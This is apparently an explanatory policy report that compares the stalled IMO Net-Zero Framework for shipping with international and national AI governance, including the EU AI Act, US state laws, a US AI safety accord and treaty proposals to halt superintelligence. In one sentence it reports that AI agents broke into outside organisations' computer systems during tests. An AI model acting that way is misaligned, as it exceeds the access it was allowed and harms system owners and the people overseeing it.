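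If a ship burns 10,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil in 2028, it uses about 400 million megajoules of energy. At the 2008 average, it would emit 93.3 grams per megajoule, which is above both the easier limit of 89.6 grams and the stricter limit of 77.4 grams.

| Part of the ship's emissions | Excess | Price per tonne | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the easier limit | about 1,490 tonnes | $380 | about $567,000 |
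| Between the two limits | about 4,850 tonnes | $100 | about $485,000 |
| Total | about 6,340 tonnes | | about $1.05 million |

That is about $105 for each tonne of fuel. If the fuel costs $500 a tonne, the charge adds roughly a fifth to the bill. The money would go to a fund that rewards ships using very clean fuels and helps developing countries with the transition.

### The vote and the American threats

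In April 2025, 63 states voted for the draft, 16 voted against and 24 abstained. The United States had already walked out of the talks. Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a charge on all emissions.

After approval, the amendment's supporters still needed the votes of two thirds of the MARPOL parties voting to adopt it. It would then take effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, objected. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that governments met in October to adopt the amendment but adjourned for a year without doing so.

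The United States, which was already leaving the Paris Agreement, had threatened supporters of the plan with tariffs and extra port fees. It also threatened sanctions and visa restrictions, according to HeadTopics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026). The day before the vote, President Donald Trump denounced the plan as a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping".

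On 17 October, Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49. It needed only a simple majority, and many countries that had not declared a position supported it. A government could avoid a quarrel with Washington by voting to adjourn, without voting against the framework.

American pressure is the most likely explanation for much of the drop in support. Fourteen fewer states voted against the delay than had voted for the draft six months earlier, although the text had not changed. The opposition had other causes too. Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Russia had their own reasons to oppose the plan, and Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the EU.

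### The return of the framework in 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework. Governments kept it under consideration at the spring session and agreed to two more rounds of talks. After the September round, observers thought that at least two thirds of states supported a central system for pricing and collecting the charge, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026).

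No vote followed. The adjourned session was due to resume on 4 December, but the committee preparing for it used that day to continue its meeting. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said governments wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could complicate implementing the rules later (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

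Governments instead agreed on the outline of a weaker text, described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The text starts with one limit that later splits into two, but the date of the split and the targets are undecided. Shipowners could also comply by investing in projects to cut shipping emissions, and could earn a return on them. This idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

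Governments will negotiate the new text in April 2027 and could adopt it that October. Tonga warned that the paper only postponed the main disputes. Tuvalu said it might take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

### The American objections and the replies

The US government argues that the framework would promote expensive fuels that are in short supply, and would make existing fleets and world trade less reliable. It wants rules that restrict no type of fuel and avoid mandates (National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026)), and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme. It also objects to the framework on grounds of authority. After the December meeting, a State Department spokesman said the United States would never let international organisations dictate how American companies do business, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*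 (2026).

The point about fuel is serious because ammonia and methanol made with renewable power cost several times as much as oil, and producers make very little of them. A group of oil-producing states adds that a framework without consensus would not work, and that the costs could widen inequality between countries.

Supporters reply that fuel producers will not build plants until they know that ships must buy the fuel. Large ships last about 25 years, so an owner ordering one now needs to know what rules will apply in the 2040s. European and Pacific governments also want the charge to be mandatory because a voluntary scheme could not guarantee money for the countries most exposed to climate change. MARPOL allows two thirds of the voting parties to adopt an amendment, so consensus is not required.

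Parts of the industry agree with the supporters. The Danish shipping company Maersk and the German shipowners' association want global rules. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main industry body, also favours a global framework but has called for adjustments to win over more governments.

### Why the opposition succeeded

The ballast rule cost shipowners money, but it protected American pipes and fisheries, and Congress had already demanded something like it. The Net-Zero Framework offered little that the US government valued. The United States is the world's largest oil producer, and American importers would pay part of the charge through higher freight rates.

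Under MARPOL, a state cannot easily avoid such costs by staying out. Article 16 lets a party reject an amendment but then treats it as a non-party for that amendment, so its ships fall under the no-more-favourable-treatment clause in other parties' ports. The United States would gain even less than most from opting out, since foreign ships carry nearly all its overseas trade. Its best chance of avoiding the costs was to prevent adoption. When a treaty's rules effectively reach non-parties, a powerful opponent has more reason to oppose them early.

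The October vote was easy for that opponent to sway. Suppose a government values the framework at 50 and sees a one-in-ten chance that its vote will decide the result. Voting for the framework is then worth 5. If the government expects an American penalty of 8 for doing so, it does better to support a delay, even if it hopes the framework passes. If enough governments reason this way, they can defeat a measure that most of them want, and Washington doesn't have to punish any of them. Supporters could have reduced this risk by promising to retaliate together, but they had not done so.

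A holdout would find it much harder to stop inspections under rules already in force, because port officials carry them out every day in dozens of countries. It would have to threaten each government repeatedly over routine decisions. The ballast convention shows that an agreement can influence a non-party before it takes effect, but by then its negotiators had adopted a final text, with limits that manufacturers could design for.

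Even without the IMO, governments that support a shipping charge can still impose one on ships that use their ports. Since 2024 the EU has made ships of every flag pay for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, counting half the emissions if the voyage starts or ends outside the EU. Much of that pollution occurs on the high seas, so the legal basis is less secure than for a double-hull requirement. German shipowners complain that such regional rules put them at a disadvantage because competitors that trade elsewhere do not pay.

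## AI rules made so far without the main producing states

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Other governments therefore mostly have to regulate models that foreign companies have already trained. Since 2023, governments have negotiated a human rights treaty, several declarations on military AI and a United Nations forum. The EU has also passed a law that imposes duties on any developer that sells there.

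The treaty and the declarations have had almost no visible effect on American or Chinese policy. The EU law has had more influence, because most large American developers want European customers and agreed to follow its code of practice. Several American states have since written laws with similar aims, although most of their wording comes from American sources.

### Who produces frontier AI

In 2025, American developers released 59 notable AI models, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight, according to Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Notable models are not necessarily frontier models, and the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese systems.

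The gap in spending is larger. Private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the EU offered up to 10 billion euros of public money for as many as seven large AI computing centres.

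France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are the best-known developers elsewhere in the West. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of a model's size and cost. By published estimates, neither company had done so by July 2026. Mistral increasingly earns money by renting out computing capacity. It depends on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

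A country without a frontier developer can also lose access to frontier models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Buyers of American maize could turn to other exporters. A country cut off from American models could turn to Chinese ones that are nearly as good and free to download, but it would then depend on China, the other main producer.

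### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. It is the first binding treaty on AI. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part, and neither did any country in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

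The convention requires parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, tell people where appropriate that they are dealing with a machine, and give people harmed by an AI system a way to seek a remedy. They must also consider whether to ban some uses. No court enforces these requirements, and parties only report to one another.

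Article 3 decides how far these duties extend, and it leaves out much of what frontier developers do.

- The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures". American negotiators wanted this choice.
- Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside it altogether.
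- Research on systems that nobody can use yet is also outside, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. Most of the work of training a new model would therefore escape.

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The United States has not ratified it, so its only duty as a signatory is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The main producing states cannot block the convention, because it takes effect after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. But a year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

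American policy matches the convention in one area. In an April 2025 memo, President Donald Trump's budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep people in charge of it and offer appeals. A European government applying the convention to its own agencies would do much the same. But the memo carried these requirements over from a Biden policy of March 2024, two months before the Council of Europe adopted the convention, so the convention cannot be their source.

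### Declarations on military AI

The convention exempts defence, so governments have addressed military AI at a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. None of the resulting declarations is binding. The United States and China both endorsed the first, a general call for responsible use issued in The Hague. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action".

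At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The declaration's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible rules but fear limiting themselves while their rivals do not. Some delegates blamed tension between the United States and Europe. A researcher at the UN's disarmament institute said that several governments were wary of a more concrete document. Endorsements fell as the texts became more specific, as one would expect if endorsing the early texts committed governments to little.

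There is also little reason to expect stigma to work as it did with landmines. By the late 1990s many armies thought they could manage without mines, whereas the largest armies now expect AI to improve their targeting, planning and cyber operations. A government also loses no sales or supplies by staying out of the declaration.

### The UN dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Members exchange views at the dialogue but cannot adopt binding rules there. It has many more members than the other forums, including nearly all the countries that took no part in the European treaty.

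The United States has opposed even this. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

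China supports the UN process and presents itself as the champion of countries that other forums leave out. In July 2026 it also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Supporting the UN process places few demands on China, because the dialogue cannot require anything of Chinese companies. China was already regulating AI services at home before the dialogue began, largely to control the content they provide to the public.

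### The EU's rules for developers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has much more force because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Certain openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

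The law leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

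A company that does not sign the code must still obey Article 55 and find its own way to show that it complies. Schwab and colleagues point out that developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but that only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. A later package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone, so the most detailed rules apply only to companies that volunteered for them.

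Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the law against these developers. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

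### How developers responded

A foreign developer can respond to a law like this in three ways: follow it everywhere, follow it only in Europe, or keep the product out of Europe. Let *R* be the profit it makes in Europe before the cost of the rules, and *c* the cost of complying there. Let *s* be what it saves by using a weaker standard elsewhere, and *d* the cost of running two standards side by side. Its losses are then

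- *c* + *s* if it follows the law everywhere,
- *c* + *d* if it follows the law only in Europe,
- *R* if it leaves.

It will choose the smallest. The law spreads beyond Europe when *d* is greater than *s*, that is, when two standards cost more than one strict one.

Experts disagree about the size of *d*. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that AI rules are easier to divide by market than the EU's privacy law was. Companies rebuilt their data storage and processing systems to meet the privacy law, and then had no reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. An AI company can serve every market with the same model and write longer documents for Europe. Iradukunda argues, by contrast, that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself. A company would have to train or adapt a separate model to avoid them elsewhere, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for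 companies that sign it.

Each argument seems right about a different part of the law. If a developer tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen and then adds a safeguard, customers in Texas get the same safer model as customers in Germany unless the company does the extra work of removing it. Signatories also send reports to the Commission's AI Office, but a company can write those for Europe alone.

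It is harder to show that the EU caused the safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. The code built on what these companies were already doing. For the companies that signed, the main change was probably that a regulator could now check promises they had made voluntarily. This makes the promises harder to drop when a competitor pulls ahead, but there has been too little enforcement to know how much harder.

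Some developers have withheld or delayed products in Europe. Meta's licences for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model (September 2024) and for Llama 4 (April 2025) gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU. People in Europe could still use products that others had built with the models. Google, OpenAI and Apple have each launched AI features months later in Europe than in the United States. The companies mostly blamed European privacy or competition law, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply when most of these delays began.

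An Italian case shows how the three responses can mix. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. When the service returned, it had an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. In the same week OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. OpenAI did not attribute that setting to Italy's order, but the timing suggests that the order at least sped up the change.

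The EU is in a weaker position than China was when it turned away American maize. Software costs almost nothing to deliver, so a developer that leaves Europe loses only future revenue there and, unlike a maize exporter, has no unsold cargo at sea. European businesses would also suffer if they lost the best models, which gives governments a reason not to order a recall. Models that anyone can download are even harder to control, because a company in Europe can run one without buying anything from its developer.

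### Did American states copy the EU?

Some American states regulated AI while the federal government did not, as happened with climate policy after Kyoto. California passed the first law on frontier developers, SB 53, in September 2025. The law requires frontier AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. Utah considered a similar bill, HB 286, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

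| | EU law and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | All developers of models with systemic risk | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue of at least $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days |
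| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Failed in 2026 |

The details seem to come mostly from American sources. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 also used it. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A comparison by Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the EU rules have no direct counterpart to this category or to California's "critical safety incidents". Utah took its numbers from California.

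California also had a chance to adopt the EU code directly. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that had signed the code as complying with state law. The final act lets the state accept a federal rule, but not a foreign one, in place of its own incident-reporting requirement.

The EU may still have made these laws easier to pass. Two months before SB 53 became law, most of the companies it covers had promised the EU that they would write safety plans and report incidents, so doing nearly the same for California added little to their costs. Anthropic endorsed the bill. American manufacturers similarly supported a federal law on refrigerants after redesigning their products for other markets. But the AI companies had also published safety plans before the EU code, so they might have been almost as willing to accept California's law without it.

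### Federal action against state and EU rules

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a team of lawyers solely to contest state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to any state whose AI rules the administration considers too burdensome. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 claiming that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

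These moves had some effect before any court ruled on them. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law that mainly requires giving people notice. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a state House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat and plans to reintroduce the bill.

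Only Congress can clearly override state law, and it has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against such a freeze.

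The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that July, covers developers above the same 10^26 threshold. The original bill would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the revised bill passes, California's rules could lead to a federal duty on frontier developers.

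The administration has also pressured the EU. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. That spring, American diplomats sent the Commission a letter objecting to the draft code of practice. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners from the United States over rules and campaigns on online content.

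Most of these threats concerned the EU's laws on social media, competition and digital taxes. The EU has kept the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on schedule but postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. American pressure was one likely reason. European companies and several member states had also asked for a delay, and the technical standards were late. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He thinks countries without a frontier developer would do better to regulate how people use AI than to try to constrain the companies that build it.

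### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen middle powers (economically significant states other than the United States and China). They searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills, as they stood on 30 July 2026, for provisions on assessing risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law.

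The gap is widest for testing. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, of which six were binding. Only two of those, Article 55 of the EU law and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act, bind the company that built the model. Even two may be too many, since according to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding testing duty on a developer. In 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation under evaluation could do the testing itself. Most did not specify what result would count as a failure.

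Rules on risk assessment look much the same. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Outside the EU and South Korea, the only mandatory language is in bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria that had not passed. Britain accounts for a third of the provisions that make public authorities responsible for assessing risk, and it mostly studies models without requiring anything of their developers. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major developers have not signed it.

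The EU has influenced these countries mainly through its idea of stricter rules for high-risk uses, which several have adopted. None has adopted its separate category of general-purpose models by name, although South Korea also ties some duties to properties of the model. Most governments have chosen to regulate the domestic hospitals, banks and employers they already supervise.

This leaves the EU with few partners when it deals with an American developer. If Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil imposed the same binding duties, a company would save less by keeping a weaker standard (*s* would fall) and lose much more by withdrawing from every market that imposed them. Schwab and colleagues argue that each government could close some of the gaps in its own law without waiting for an international agreement.

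### What the producers have arranged themselves

While opposing outside rules, the two producers have begun to make arrangements of their own. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for advanced AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

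1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It names no common auditor and sets no standard testing method.

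The third layer resembles the EU code, which generally expects signatories to have independent experts evaluate their riskiest models. Four of the six companies had already signed the code or its safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, but the accord may still have brought it closer to the European standard. However, AI agents from American companies had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests that summer, which gave the White House and the companies a more immediate reason to act.

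Four days earlier, at the end of a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Its fact sheet did not define "incident". Kratsios wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the accounts of what they agreed on AI differ.

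- Trump said the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would take place.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
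- The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither of these. It says that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

If Bessent is right, both governments accepted in November a central idea of the military declaration they had declined to endorse in February. There is no sign that the declaration persuaded them. Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in their official statements. The Shenzhen promise covers more weapons, but only one side has described it in public.

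Rivalry limits how far these arrangements can go. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI at the same gathering in Shenzhen. A new US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent defended the human-control agreement as separate from this competition, and said in the same interview that American companies had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

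## Proposals for an AI agreement that starts without the main producing states

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how capable its AI models become. Some campaigners want other countries to write a treaty with such limits, bring it into force among themselves, and then press the two producers to join. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed human abilities at almost every task. They think nobody yet knows how to control such a system.

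A coalition of middle powers could threaten to stop buying AI services from the producers or to stop supplying them with chipmaking equipment. Lost sales would probably not change the policy of a government that expects superintelligence within a few years. Losing the equipment would hurt more, but most supplier countries depend on the United States for their security, and several have recently moved closer to it.

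### The middle-power proposal

Conjecture, a British AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, published the most detailed plan in late 2025. It starts from the weak position of countries that cannot build frontier AI. Such a country can ally with a superpower and hope the superpower still respects its independence after winning the AI race. Conjecture and ControlAI call this the "Vassal's Wager" and think most middle powers would do better to stop the race together.

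Members would accept limits on their own AI development, with inspections to verify them. Towards outsiders they would act in stages.

1. From the start, members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, members impose penalties that they have agreed in advance. These begin with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions, and end with a complete economic blockade.
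3. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

All members would impose each penalty at the same time. A state outside the agreement would know in advance what would trigger a penalty, and any retaliation would have to target the whole group. The 2025 shipping talks lacked this protection, and American threats against individual governments helped delay the vote.

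The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Neither superpower could block it by staying out. Rich countries would find the population condition harder to meet. The EU, Britain and Japan produce about a quarter of world output but have only about 8 percent of the world's people, so they would need India, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

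Neither condition concerns AI. A coalition could reach both thresholds without the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, and would then control none of the main inputs to advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was based on consumption of the restricted chemicals, so its members were bound to account for a substantial share of the market by the time the treaty took effect.

The authors expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, much as in Barrett's model of the Montreal Protocol. They also think the superpowers' rivalry could eventually help. If China joined, the United States might join too, to avoid being isolated against China and the rest of the coalition. But if China stopped developing frontier AI, the United States would also have a better chance of reaching superintelligence first. It might then feel safe enough to stop, or decide that it could win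 the race.

### The claim to self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first if an attack is about to happen and nothing else can stop it. A company training a model in its own country fits neither case, because it is not attacking anyone and any harm might come years later or never.

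The coalition could not solve this problem by writing a new right into its treaty. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other agreement, and a non-party would not have agreed to give up the Charter's protection. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Council condemned the attack unanimously.

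States that break the ban on force usually still claim self-defense, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute. It also finds that the ban has been highly effective at stopping states from forcing treaties on one another. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state accepted it because of an unlawful threat of force. A producer that joined under threat of attack could therefore leave once the threat faded.

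The proposal responds that AI is different from nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other for decades, whereas the first country to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody could close. If so, it would be too late to act after an actual attack. That is a reason to change the law, but states have not changed it. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could also start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

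The trade restrictions do not depend on this claim. Governments already control exports for security reasons, and world trade rules include a security exception. However, a producing state could dispute whether the exception covers a ban on AI services.

### The MIRI draft, which starts with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but would begin with the two main producers, the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

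The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. To make these limits enforceable, governments would have to move every large group of AI chips into monitored buildings. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

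The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and could admit others later. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave other countries more power. Its council had ten elected members alongside the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) attributes the change to the two countries' substantial lead in AI.

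As MIRI describes the plan, the coalition would first try to attract countries that stayed outside by offering supervised access to its computers, technical help and to pay a share of the costs. It would also refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and ban AI services developed in those countries. Citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend a year helping to disable its own large computing clusters.

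MIRI's *Summary* says that if sanctions failed, states could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. *Article XII* of the earlier version also based such operations on Article 51 of the Charter and said that self-defence might require pre-emptive action. The legal objection is the same as before, but if the United States and China led the coalition, neither would veto a Security Council resolution authorising force, so the coalition might be able to act lawfully.

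| | Middle-power proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Any countries willing to join | United States and China |
| Takes effect | At 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of population | When the two leading states agree |
| Main task at the start | Bringing in the producers | Bringing in everyone else |
| Chip supply | Depends on which countries join | Mostly under the founders' influence |
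| Force against outsiders | In extreme cases | If other measures fail |

The two plans could fit together. The middle-power plan would include verification rules like MIRI's and add ways to press absent producers to accept them. The MIRI draft does not need these because it takes effect only after the two producers have agreed.

### Two earlier schemes

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. It would assess each government's oversight and leave companies to their national regulators, as the UN's aviation agency audits countries' supervision of airlines. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries and stop selling those countries advanced chips.

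A ban on goods made with the help of AI would affect far more trade than a ban on AI services alone, but it would also be much harder to enforce. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but dropped the idea because they could not detect which goods had been made that way. Customs officers would have the same trouble telling whether an AI system had helped design a car part.

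Cullen O'Keefe's essay "Chips for Peace" (*Lawfare*, July 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The United States, one of the two main producers, would lead this scheme, so it gives little guidance to a coalition that must begin without either.

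### What lost sales would cost a producer

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that one producer's AI companies earn $100 billion a year, 30 percent of it in coalition countries, and that half of this revenue is profit. If the coalition stops buying, the companies lose

$100 billion × 0.30 × 0.50 = $15 billion a year.

Joining the treaty also has a cost. Suppose the producer's government thinks that superintelligence would be worth $2 trillion to the first country to build it, and that the treaty would reduce its own chance of being first by 5 percentage points. On average it gives up

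0.05 × $2,000 billion = $100 billion.

Staying out loses $15 billion in sales a year but keeps a chance worth $100 billion, which counts once, so the result depends on how long the government expects the ban to last. The lost sales exceed the gain after about 6.7 years, or about 11.5 years if the government discounts future money at 10 percent a year, as investors often do.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, without that discount.

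| Changed assumption | Loss per year from staying out | Expected cost of joining | Years until joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | $100 billion | 6.7 |
| Coalition buys 60 percent of output | $30 billion | $100 billion | 3.3 |
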